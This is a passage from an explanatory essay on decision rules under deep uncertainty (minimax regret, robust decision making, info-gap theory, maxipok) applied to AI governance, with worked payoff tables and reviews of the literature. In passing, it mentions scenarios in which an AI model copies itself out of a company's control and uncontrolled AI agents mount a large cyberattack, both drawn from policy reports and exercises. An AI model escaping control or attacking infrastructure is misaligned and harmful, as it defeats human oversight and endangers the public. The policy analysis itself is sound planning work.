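This is awkward for AI policy because people disagree about whether a halt is possible. Two officials could both oppose a halt and agree on what Sprint and Build would achieve, but choose differently between them because only one thinks a halt could be enforced. The choice also depends on how effective a halt would be, since minimax regret selects Sprint if Halt would score above 40 in the short-hard column and Build if it would score below 40. Someone who wants money for near-term safety work therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well a halt would work, even if they oppose one.

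The result also depends on how the analyst represents doubt about Halt. If the analyst deletes Halt, the choice is Build. Keeping Halt and adding a column in which it fails, as in the discussion of maximin, makes the choice Sprint, because regret in the column where Halt works is still measured against Halt. If the analyst instead factors the chance of failure into Halt's payoff, counting a failed halt as 0, the choice changes from Sprint to Build when that chance passes about 11%.

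Leaving out the moderate options can also reverse a ranking. In the full table, Halt's largest regret of 60 is lower than Proceed's 70. If a public debate covers only those two strategies, Proceed's largest regret falls to 45 and Halt's stays at 60, so Proceed ranks higher under the rule.

Rennels and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. In each state, they compare each policy with the best path their model allows, so adding another permitted path can't change any regret. But their model limits how quickly emissions can fall, and a different limit could change the regrets.

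In reply to objections like Chernoff's, the economist Amartya Sen argued that breaking such a condition is not a fault in itself, and that the context of the choice matters. Manski thinks the question is whether breaking it makes people worse off, and he points out that minimax regret never forces a planner to choose a dominated option. That is only limited reassurance here, because neither Sprint nor Build is dominated and the government still has to choose between them.

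A better reply is that Halt is relevant. If a halt could save 45 points in the short-hard column, a government that chooses Build gives up 40 points. If a halt is impossible, the government gives up only 25. A planner who cares about avoidable losses should care about this difference. The reply is weaker if the government has already ruled out a halt for other reasons, such as its effect on civil liberties, because it then has no intention of avoiding the loss that way.

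Dividing the effort between Sprint and Build makes the problem less severe. If a mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts, the split with the smallest maximum regret puts 67% into Sprint when a halt is possible and 42% when it isn't. An even split has a maximum regret of 27.5 in the first case and 17.5 in the second. Each is only a few points above the lowest possible, so a government that can't settle whether a halt is feasible could choose the even split.

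### Ignoring likelihood

Minimax regret gives an unlikely state as much influence as a likely one. Suppose a planner thinks there is only a 2% chance of short timelines and an even chance that alignment is hard. Build then has an expected value of 86.7 and Sprint has 57.6. Minimax regret still picks Sprint, because Build has a regret of 40 in a state that the planner thinks has a 1% chance.

Defenders can reply that this planner shouldn't use the rule. Dominitz and Manski present it as a way to choose without a probability distribution, and someone with credible probabilities can maximize expected value. But many planners are in between. They can't give an exact probability for short timelines and hard alignment, but they would confidently reject 99%.

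Manski describes a version of minimax regret, which statisticians call *gamma-minimax regret*, for planners who can set upper and lower limits on the probabilities. The planner calculates the highest average regret each strategy could have within those limits, then picks the strategy for which that figure is lowest.

Suppose the government will say only that the short-hard state is no more than 50% likely. Build's expected regret is then highest when short-hard, where its regret is 40, and short-easy, where it is 15, are each 50% likely, which gives 27.5. Sprint's is highest when long-hard is certain, which gives 35. The government therefore chooses Build, as it would with any limit below 80%. A limit on the long-hard state alone would instead favour Sprint, lowering its highest expected regret and leaving Build's at 40.

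## The case for strategies that are good enough in most futures

Minimax regret depends only on a strategy's largest regret, while robust satisficing uses more of the outcomes in its row. In the AI table, that meant counting the columns in which a strategy was good enough. Analysts who advise water agencies or energy ministries rarely have a finished table. They use a computer to build one, and they spend much of their effort finding out where each strategy fails.

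### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, RAND researchers who distrusted the organisation's combat models challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying the models were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

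RDM's answer is that a model can be useful for testing plans even if it is no good for forecasting. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast the method with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. An RDM study usually goes through these steps:

1. **Build a model.** The people involved say what they can do, what they can't control and how they will judge the results. The analyst writes a simulation that connects the three.
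2. **List strategies.** These may come from public debate or from a plan that an agency already has.
3. **Generate futures.** Each future is one full set of values for the uncertain inputs. The ranges should be wide enough to include the views of everyone in the dispute.
4. **Score every strategy in every future,** by its payoff or by its regret.
5. **Find the conditions for failure.** An algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a strategy misses its goal. For a water agency this might be "demand grows quickly and rainfall drops by a tenth".
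6. **Revise and repeat.** People design a strategy that repairs the weakness, often by choosing a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears. The analyst then tests the new strategy in the same way.

The government in the AI table carried out a simple version of the last two steps. It saw that Build's only bad payoff was in the short-hard column, and it added an emergency plan.

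Robust decision making (RDM) starts with the strategies and looks for the conditions under which each would fail, whereas conventional decision analysis first seeks agreement on probabilities and then ranks the strategies. For example, Kokotajlo and Erdil can disagree about when AI will arrive and still agree that a doctoral programme will come too late if AI arrives within five years.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

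In one of the first RDM studies, published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-emission technology. They compared doing nothing, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had gained enough market share or clearly failed to.

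The model simulated many producers choosing between energy technologies with imperfect information, some of it from one another. Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for its thirty uncertain inputs from published research and discarded combinations that did not reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Too many combinations remained, so they used an algorithm to pick a varied sample of 1,611. Although all of these matched the past, their projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

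Robalino and Lempert then calculated each policy's regret in each future, measured in world economic output. Doing nothing and the subsidy alone did consistently worse than the tax alone and the combination. The choice between those last two depended mostly on five inputs, four about how easily new technology spreads and one about the damage from climate change. The tax alone did better where technology spread smoothly and warming did little harm, and the combination did better in most other futures. The combination was only slightly behind where it did worse, whereas the tax alone was often far behind.

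The study didn't settle how likely these conditions were. It included a chart that plotted the probability of serious obstacles to new technology against the probability of high climate damage and showed which policy was better at each point, so readers could look up the better policy for their own estimates. In Mogensen and Thorstad's summary, the combination is preferable when both probabilities are moderate or large.

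Finally, Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to vary the inputs they had held fixed and search for futures that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones. This is a much harder test than most policy advice gets, but the search could find only failures that the model could produce. It could not find a political backlash against subsidies, for example, unless someone had programmed that into the model.

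### Lempert's argument

Lempert considers expected value suitable for some decisions. In 2006 he and his colleagues wrote that analysts should look for the optimal strategy when risks are well defined, but that robustness may be a better criterion when uncertainty is deep. One reason is that long-range forecasts are so often wrong. Another is that when the case for a policy depends on a forecast, opponents can attack the forecast and never discuss the policy, which might be sound even if the forecast is wrong.

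Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, applies this to society as a whole. The Great Acceleration is the unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet over the past 75 years, and Lempert thinks some kind of social transformation is now inevitable. It is sure to surprise both experts and decision-makers. In these conditions, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Lempert wants experts to use several models instead of one, plan to learn as they go, and work out robust solutions with the people who have to live with them. He believes this could repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public.

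Whether people decide better this way is an empirical question, as Lempert and his colleagues acknowledged in 2006. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new to have a track record on policies whose results take decades to appear. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour robust decision making (RDM) over other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask whether robust satisficing makes sense in theory.

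### A committee of probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad focus on a planner whose evidence fits many different sets of probabilities. Philosophers sometimes picture a committee in which each member holds one of these sets. The planner needs a rule for turning the members' probabilities into a choice.

Several existing rules let one or two probability functions in a set decide how a strategy is judged. One permits any strategy that ranks first under at least one function. Another ranks each strategy by its lowest expected value under any function, and a third combines the lowest with the highest. Mogensen and Thorstad find it hard to justify relying on one or two extreme functions when many others give different results. Under robust satisficing, every function counts toward the choice.

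Members could each vote only for the strategy they think is best, with the most votes winning. Mogensen and Thorstad interpret Martin Starr's domain criterion this way. Alternatively, members could approve every strategy whose expected value they consider good enough, with the most widely approved strategy winning. Mogensen and Thorstad interpret robust satisficing as this second system, known as approval voting.

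The two voting systems can give different results. The four expected-value planners in the AI example each preferred a different strategy, so if each votes only for a favourite, the result is a four-way tie. If they instead approve every strategy with an expected value of at least 50, Sprint wins with three approvals, while Proceed and Build get two each and Halt gets none.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for approval voting is that it works better when some options are similar. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefers the tax alone. If each member votes for one policy, the mix wins. Now suppose there are two versions of the mix, one with a more generous subsidy, and the mix's supporters split evenly between them. Each version gets 30%, and the tax wins with 40%, although most of the committee still prefers either mix to the tax. With approval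 voting, most members who approve one version would probably approve the other too, so the tax would not win in this way. The problem may be worse for policies than for elections, because an analyst can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which other strategies are available. RDM studies usually define it by regret, which does depend on them. Suppose a strategy in the AI table passes in a column if it comes within 25 points of the best payoff there. Sprint and Build then pass in three columns each. If the government deletes Halt, Build passes in all four and Sprint still passes in three, so removing an option that was not winning breaks the tie. Chernoff's objection to minimax regret therefore applies here too. With a fixed payoff threshold, deleting Halt would leave every other strategy's count unchanged.

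Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defended regret in 2003 by saying that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it's much more important that adding options doesn't distort the result. They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better than regret does. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have stopped it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

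Someone still has to choose the fixed threshold, and in the AI table the winning strategy depended on that choice. A government planning for superintelligence might agree that extinction is unacceptable but still have no obvious place to set the threshold among the outcomes in which people survive.

### Whether counting brings probabilities back

A planner who says that a strategy is good enough in *most* futures needs a way to measure how many that is. Starr gave equal weight to every possible set of probabilities, which amounts to putting a probability on each set. By Savage's argument, the planner can then average these sets into a single set of probabilities, which is the starting point RDM was meant to avoid.

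The weights can change the choice. Among the four planners, Sprint won at a threshold of 50. If the committee instead includes every possible assignment of credences to the four columns, all weighted equally, Build wins with the same payoffs and threshold. Build reaches 50 for 83% of the members, Sprint for 79%, Proceed for 50% and Halt for practically none.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights on a committee are probabilities only if exactly one member is right and the planner doesn't know which. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that incomplete evidence should sometimes leave a person with an incomplete opinion. On that view, the whole committee, rather than any single member, represents the right opinion, so counting members doesn't estimate which one is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will convince. One problem is that writers on RDM often describe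 the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that there is a correct set to find.

The reply also doesn't help someone who counts states of the world, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one of those states is the true one. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues noted in 1972 that counting acceptable outcomes gives the same ranking as weighting the states equally and assigning a payoff of 1 to each acceptable outcome and 0 to any other. Build reached 60 in three of the four columns of the AI table, so counting columns was equivalent to giving it a 75% chance of success. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge that the method relies on unstated probabilities harder to answer here, and they seem to be right.

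An RDM study can identify the conditions under which a policy does better, and that finding doesn't depend on how many of the simulated futures meet them. In that model, the tax alone does better when technology spreads easily and climate damage is low, whether 100 or 1,000 of the 1,611 futures fit that description. The government still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, but it can make that judgement at the end, about one or two conditions, instead of at the beginning, about thirty inputs.

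### Whether good enough is better than best

Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who find their options one at a time. Someone viewing houses can sensibly take the first good one, because more searching takes time and money. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think this reasoning supports robust satisficing. People in a robust decision making (RDM) study do invent new strategies along the way, but they apply robust satisficing to strategies they can already compare side by side.

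Settling for less in that situation is closer to an idea of the philosopher Michael Slote. In his example, a dying man in a fairy tale gets one wish and asks that his family be comfortably well off, although he could have asked for more and would have preferred it. Slote's view that this can be rational is contentious, and it seems to allow dominated strategies. For example, a government could choose a climate policy that meets its targets over one that cuts emissions further in every future at no extra cost.

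Mogensen and Thorstad reply that passing the test can be necessary for choosing a strategy without being sufficient. The planner first finds the strategies that are good enough in the most futures, then removes the dominated ones and chooses among the rest on other grounds. In the AI table, Sprint and Halt both reach 30 in every column, and a government could choose Sprint for its higher average payoff.

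Mogensen and Thorstad think the most serious doubt comes from their own comparison with elections. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but there are many other voting methods, and some need no threshold. Until someone shows that approval voting is better than the other methods too, the case for robustness isn't a case for satisficing. Their defence works best for a rule that uses a fixed threshold and counts sets of probabilities, whereas most RDM studies use regret and count futures.

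### How far anyone has applied RDM to AI

RAND says it uses RDM for water planning, energy and coastal resilience. For AI there are mainly proposals. A detailed one from 2023 would simulate AI developers, governments and the public as separate agents. Its uncertain inputs include the speed of capability gains, the number of secret laboratories and the public's willingness to push back. The policies to test include licences, audits and controls on computer chips. An algorithm would look for combinations of policies that do well in the worst scenarios, and the analyst would then test them in tens of thousands more scenarios.

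In 2026, one author proposed building a shared open-source model for think tanks, or setting up a consultancy that would adapt one to each client. The author recalled that people worried about AI had been unprepared for the founding of OpenAI, and wanted think tanks to have responses ready for shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The author did not know of anyone doing this kind of work for AI governance.

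There seems to be no full counterexample. Gan's search for policies that limit both risk and delay comes closest, but it varies far fewer factors than a robust decision making (RDM) study would. Jones ran a model 10 million times with different inputs to see how the best level of spending varied, but did not look for a strategy that does well enough across the runs.

Others have borrowed the idea without the simulations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. For example, current policies have no clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha recommends testing plans against many futures, as RDM does, and proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers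 and government agencies would file their plans for each scenario, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommend investments that they expect to be useful whenever AI arrives, but they support these recommendations with arguments rather than a model.

RAND's tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence are easy to confuse with RDM. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people played senior US officials advising the president. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned about a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

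An RDM study tests a few strategies in thousands of futures, whereas these exercises put several groups of people through the same future. The aim was to learn what officials would want to know and what they would wish they had prepared, and nobody scored the players' choices. The players wanted above all to know who was behind the attack, because their preferred responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible. They also wanted faster analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance. Smith and colleagues use games because the important relationships in the problem are still unclear, and an RDM analyst has to write those relationships into a model before running it. The exercises could therefore help with RDM's first step, but they can't show which strategy holds up best.

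### What an AI model would contain

A model of AI futures would need to cover how quickly capabilities grow, how much safety research reduces the danger, how rivals react and how well governments enforce their rules. The evidence on these is uneven. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but rate predictions of specific dates and economic effects low. Robalino and Lempert could discard futures that didn't fit fifty years of data. Someone modelling AI could check capability growth against recent years, but couldn't check the rest against an earlier arrival of superintelligence, because there hasn't been one.

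The effect of safety research would be one of the largest guesses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the chance of aligned AI starts near zero with no research and approaches certainty as research continues, with each year adding less than the one before. A simple formula with that shape is:

Chance of alignment = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here T is the number of years of research before deployment and λ is the speed of learning. Suppose a government wants at least an 80% chance of alignment, and its plan fails if a careless rival deploys first. The table uses invented values for λ, 0.6 for fast research and 0.2 for slow research.

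| | Fast research, rival in 5 years | Fast research, rival in 12 years | Slow research, rival in 5 years | Slow research, rival in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause for 3 years** | 83% | 83% | 45% | 45% |
| **Pause for 10 years** | Rival first | 99.8% | Rival first | 86% |
| **Pause until the chance is 80%** | 80% | 80% | Rival first | 80% |

The three-year pause fails when research is slow, and the ten-year pause fails when the rival is early. An analyst might therefore suggest the flexible pause in the last row, which ends after 2.7 years if research is fast and after 8 years if it is slow. It fails only when research is slow and the rival is early. No pause length works in that future, so the next strategy to test would be one that delays the rival, such as a treaty.

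In this model, the flexible pause meets the requirement whenever either fixed pause does, whatever the speed of research and the rival's date. The government can learn that without assigning any probabilities. But when research is fast and the rival is late, the flexible pause gives an 80% chance of alignment when 99.8% was possible, and a rule that only checks whether the requirement is met doesn't count that loss. The result also assumes that researchers can tell when the chance has reached 80%. If their tests make AI look safer than it is, the flexible pause ends too soon.

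### Two threshold rules for AI

Bostrom's rule of thumb *maxipok* is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Maxipok divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, as robust satisficing does. Unlike RDM, it needs credences, because the planner has to compare probabilities of success.

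Suppose a payoff of at least 40 in the AI table is acceptable, and the planner has credences of 0.6 in short timelines and 0.3 in hard alignment. Halt is then certain to be acceptable, while Sprint and Build each have an 82% chance and Proceed has a 70% chance. The rule therefore picks Halt, although Halt's expected value is 42.1 and Build's is 72.8. But Bostrom might not count a permanent halt as acceptable, since his list of catastrophes includes permanent stagnation.

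In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok depends on nearly every future being either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If futures without a catastrophe differ greatly in value, people might do as much good by improving those futures as by making catastrophe less likely. They could, for instance, influence which values and institutions become entrenched after advanced AI arrives. Maxipok doesn't count such improvements. The criticism is weaker if a society that survives with its options open will probably correct its mistakes.

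OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This makes human control a threshold that no benefit can outweigh, whereas an expected-value calculation would usually let a large enough benefit make up for losing it.

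The suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even with a perfect measure of capability, the companies would also need a standard for adequate safeguards. A lenient standard would let development continue much as before, but a strict one could stop it at the next limit until someone worked out how to meet the standard, and the rule would then lead to the same choice as maximin.

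## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. It starts from a single best estimate and considers larger and larger departures from it, whereas RDM tests plans against futures spread across the whole range the parties think possible.

### An estimate, a horizon and a requirement

An info-gap analysis needs three things:

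- **A best estimate** of something the planner doesn't know, such as the number of years until advanced AI.
- **A family of nested sets around the estimate,** S(h), one for each value of h from zero upward. Ben-Haim calls h the *horizon of uncertainty*. When h is 0, the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. If the estimate is 8 years and h is the proportional error, S(0.25) runs from 6 to 10 years and S(0.5) from 4 to 12.
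- **A requirement,** r, which is the lowest payoff the planner would accept.

A plan's *robustness* is the largest h at which it still meets the requirement in the worst case:

Robustness(x, r) = the largest h for which u(x, s) ≥ r for every s in S(h)

The planner picks the plan with the highest robustness, without having to specify how large the error is. Robustness falls as the requirement r rises, because a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error.

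Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, also covers pleasant surprises. If w is a windfall, a payoff well above the requirement, then:

Opportuneness(x, w) = the smallest h for which u(x, s) ≥ w for at least one s in S(h)

A low number is good here, because it means that a small error in the right direction could produce the windfall.

### A timeline estimate of eight years

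In a made-up example, a foundation's best estimate is that advanced AI is 8 years away. Near-term safety work yields 4 units of benefit a year until AI arrives. Long-term work, such as training new researchers, yields nothing for 4 years and then 10 units a year until AI arrives. If the estimate is right, near-term work yields 32 units and long-term work yields 40, so a foundation that trusted its estimate would choose long-term work.

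Both plans do worse the sooner AI comes, so the worst case at horizon h is that AI arrives after 8(1 − h) years. Near-term work then yields 32(1 − h). Long-term work yields 40 − 80h, or nothing once h passes 0.5. Setting each yield equal to r gives the robustness:

- Near-term work: 1 − r/32
- Long-term work: 0.5 − r/80

| Requirement | Near-term robustness | Earliest arrival it can withstand | Long-term robustness | Earliest arrival it can withstand |
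|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | **0.69** | 2.5 years | 0.38 | 5 years |
| **20** | **0.38** | 5 years | 0.25 | 6 years |
| **30** | 0.06 | 7.5 years | **0.13** | 7 years |

The two plans are equally robust at a requirement of about 26.7. Below that, near-term work wins even though the estimate favours long-term work.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. One option looks better on the best available model but is much more uncertain, and the right choice depends on how much the planner needs. Sometimes a regulator sets the requirement, for example by capping the probability of failure at one in a million a year. A stockbroker who advertises maximum returns may need only to beat other brokers. The minimum requirement is much less obvious for AI safety work, as with the thresholds in robust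 satisficing.

A plan can be more robust than another but less opportune. Long-term work reaches a windfall of 60 units if AI takes 10 years, 25% longer than estimated, while near-term work would need 15 years. A foundation with a requirement of 10 must therefore choose between the more robust plan and the more opportune one. With a requirement of 30, long-term work is better on both measures. Ben-Haim expects most designers to put robustness first, and thinks they are right to be cautious.

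The uncertain quantity can also be a probability. In the AI table, suppose the government has credences of 0.6 in short timelines and 0.3 in hard alignment, and requires an expected value of at least 60. Proceed meets this requirement if the true probability of hard alignment is up to 0.39, Sprint up to 0.48 and Build up to 0.54. Halt never meets it. Build is the most robust choice because it tolerates the largest error in the government's credence in hard alignment. If the requirement were 40, Halt would be the most robust, since its expected value is at least 40 whatever the probability of hard alignment.

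### Why plan around error

The fullest general defence comes from Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*. They imagine a student choosing between two colleges for field biology, one with three relevant biologists and the other with one. If a biologist leaves the first college, the student can still get a good education there, so that choice can withstand more change. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

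Schwartz and his colleagues say a person saving for retirement can ask which investments have the highest expected return, or which will produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions. They think the second question is often better, because an expected return calculated from invented probabilities may mean very little. Simon argued that people satisfice because they have limited time and brainpower. Schwartz and his colleagues point instead to limited information, so they think even someone who could calculate perfectly should satisfice.

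Ben-Haim takes another reason to expect large errors from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. Nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, and discoveries change how people behave, so models built on past behaviour will sometimes fail. The argument applies directly to AI timelines, which depend on research discoveries. But a forecaster can extrapolate the pace of progress without knowing what each advance will be, so the argument doesn't show that forecasts are worthless.

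Robustness can sometimes show which plan is more likely to succeed, even when the probabilities are unknown. At a requirement of 10, near-term work succeeds if AI takes at least 2.5 years, and long-term work succeeds if AI takes at least 5. Near-term work therefore succeeds at every date when long-term work does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. Ben-Haim (2010) cites several "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which the most robust plan is also the most likely to succeed, but he notes that its chance of success could still be very small. These theorems also cover only the chance of meeting the requirement, so long-term work could still have the higher expected value if AI is probably about 8 years away.

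### Whether info-gap is maximin in another form

In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim described info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich replied that it was a special case of maximin, one of the oldest of those theories.

The proof in Sniedovich (2007), *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, works like a game. The foundation names a plan and an error, h, and an opponent then picks the worst arrival date within that error. The foundation scores h if the plan still meets the requirement, and 0 if it doesn't. With a requirement of 10 units, the foundation might name near-term work. If it names an error of 0.6, the worst date is 3.2 years away and the plan yields 12.8 units, so it scores 0.6. If it names 0.7, the worst date is 2.4 years away and the plan yields only 9.6 units, so it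 scores 0. The highest score it can guarantee with any plan is 0.69, by choosing near-term work. Maximin, applied to this game, therefore gives the same answer as info-gap, and Sniedovich proves that it always does.

Ben-Haim answers that the two methods can recommend different plans to someone with the same information. Suppose the foundation thinks its estimate is wrong by at most half, so that AI will take between 4 and 12 years. The worst payoff is 16 for near-term work and 0 for long-term work, so maximin recommends near-term work. But if the foundation needs 30 units, neither plan can guarantee them, and info-gap recommends long-term work because that plan can still deliver 30 units with a larger error in the estimate.

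Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, because Sniedovich applies maximin to the size of the error and Ben-Haim applies it to the payoff. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap planner as following maximin, by assuming the planner has a suitable belief about how large the error could be. But he says real planners can't adjust their beliefs to make the worst outcome acceptable. Some ecologists who use info-gap take a middle position. In a passage that *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes, they say it "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst case at each of many horizons.

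Troffaes and Gosling (2011) worked out how similar the methods are in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, using the example of a customs service deciding how many animals to test in a herd of 250 when nobody knows the chance that an animal is infected. Missing an infection costs 10 million. If the service will accept an expected cost of up to 3 million, under info-gap it should test ten animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit as long as each animal's chance of infection is below about 0.15%.

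Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap choice also has the lowest worst-case expected loss at the matching horizon. They also give two cases where the methods disagree. In the first, the losses of both options jump past the limit at the same horizon, so info-gap ranks the options equally even though one always has a lower loss. In the second, two options have the same worst-case loss at a given horizon, but one stays within the limit at larger horizons, and only info-gap prefers it. They think any reasonable person would reject info-gap's ranking in the first case and accept it in the second.

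For a planner, the dispute about novelty matters less than whether the answers are any good.

### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that info-gap covers only values near the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so there is no reason to expect a plan that does well near it to do well at the true value. He proves that extending the range of possibilities beyond the region the analysis reaches doesn't change info-gap's answer. He concludes that if the estimate is good enough for Ben-Haim to search around, the uncertainty isn't severe.

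Sniedovich shows how much an info-gap decision depends on the estimate with the example of an investor who splits money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the info-gap allocation is 60% to the first asset. If both are 20, it is 50%. If the two estimates must add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 raises that asset's share from 0% to 100%.

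Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't confined to any neighbourhood of the estimate, because the sets usually grow without limit. He also says that it measures how wrong the estimate can be before the plan fails, instead of assuming the estimate is right. He agrees that a different estimate usually changes the decision.

The objection has little force in the timeline example. Both payoffs rise steadily with time, so changing the estimate changes the robustness figures but doesn't reverse the ranking. With a requirement of 10, near-term work needs 2.5 years and long-term work needs 5, so near-term work is more robust whether the estimate is 6, 8 or 20 years. With a requirement of 30, long-term work is more robust for any estimate above 7 years, and both plans fail below that.

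Payoffs don't have to behave like that. In the AI table, Sprint is worth less under long timelines if alignment is easy. For a starker example, suppose a government can fund one of two projects. An emergency laboratory would take five years to build and have funding until year 11. An international monitoring agreement would start at once but expire after nine years, and renewing it would take a year. Each project is worth 40 if it is operating when AI arrives and 0 otherwise. The government requires a payoff of at least 30.

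| AI arrives | Before year 5 | Years 5 to 9 | Years 9 to 10 | Years 10 to 11 | After year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory** | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With an estimate of 8 years, the laboratory's nearest failure is three years away and the agreement's is one. Their robustness scores are 0.38 and 0.13, so the laboratory ranks higher under info-gap. Yet over the next 30 years the laboratory would be running for six and the agreement for 29. The sets do keep growing, as Ben-Haim says, but a plan's score depends only on where it first fails. So the most robust plan here is not the one that works under the widest range of conditions, which is what the retirement saver wanted.

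Suppose the estimate of 8 years is the average of two forecasts, 2 years and 14 years, which are about as far apart as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. The agreement would be in force if either forecast was right, while the laboratory would be running if both were wrong. Under info-gap, the agreement is the better choice for any estimate below 7 years or above 10.5, so both forecasters would choose it, although the average of their forecasts favours the laboratory.

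The laboratory is the better choice for someone with good reason to think AI will arrive within about two years of the estimate. Sniedovich says a person in that position isn't facing severe uncertainty. A careful analyst could notice the problem by repeating the calculation from several estimates, but that analysis would look a lot like RDM.

Ecologists took up info-gap early. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed the results in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*. They share Sniedovich's worries about the estimate and the local search, and they add that analysts choose the shape of the sets arbitrarily. Suppose one plan fails if AI arrives 30% sooner than estimated, and a second fails if research is 40% less productive than estimated. The second plan looks more robust because it fails at a horizon of 0.4 rather than 0.3. But an analyst who thinks the productivity estimate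 is twice as uncertain could let its error grow twice as fast. The second plan would then fail at a horizon of 0.2, and the ranking would reverse.

Hayes and colleagues also found that some users defend their results by appealing to what is plausible. In a passage that *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes, they call this ad hoc and incompatible with the theory's core premise, since info-gap is supposed to avoid judgements of likelihood. They advise against using info-gap by default but don't rule it out. The timeline example suggests that it is safe when each plan has a single point at which it starts to fail and all the plans fail in the same direction.

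### The record in AI

There appears to be no published info-gap analysis of AI strategy, but the method has long been used in other fields. Schwartz and colleagues list uses in conservation, monetary policy and port inspections. They also list one in designing neural networks to diagnose faults in machinery, but it has no bearing on AI policy. For energy planning, *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019) defines robustness as the greatest uncertainty a strategy can handle while its total cost stays under a set limit. Energy planners can usually check their estimates against past prices and demand, which AI planners mostly can't do.

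Some AI safety work discusses the choice in the timeline example, but without using info-gap theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes "anytime" measures, which developers can apply whenever they need them, from foundational research that could take many years but might make AI much safer. Since AGI might arrive before 2030, the paper advises developers to have an anytime approach ready. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

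Info-gap would rank the anytime approach higher if developers needed only a modest amount of safety. If they needed more than anytime measures could deliver by the estimated date, it would rank the foundational research higher, despite the greater risk that AI arrives before the research produces useful results. Neither group of researchers sets a minimum level of safety, and info-gap can't rank the two approaches without one.

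## No-regret policies and keeping options open

When officials who write AI policy try to plan for several futures, they usually list *no-regret policies*, measures they think are worth taking whichever future occurs. They rarely calculate a largest regret or an info-gap robustness score.

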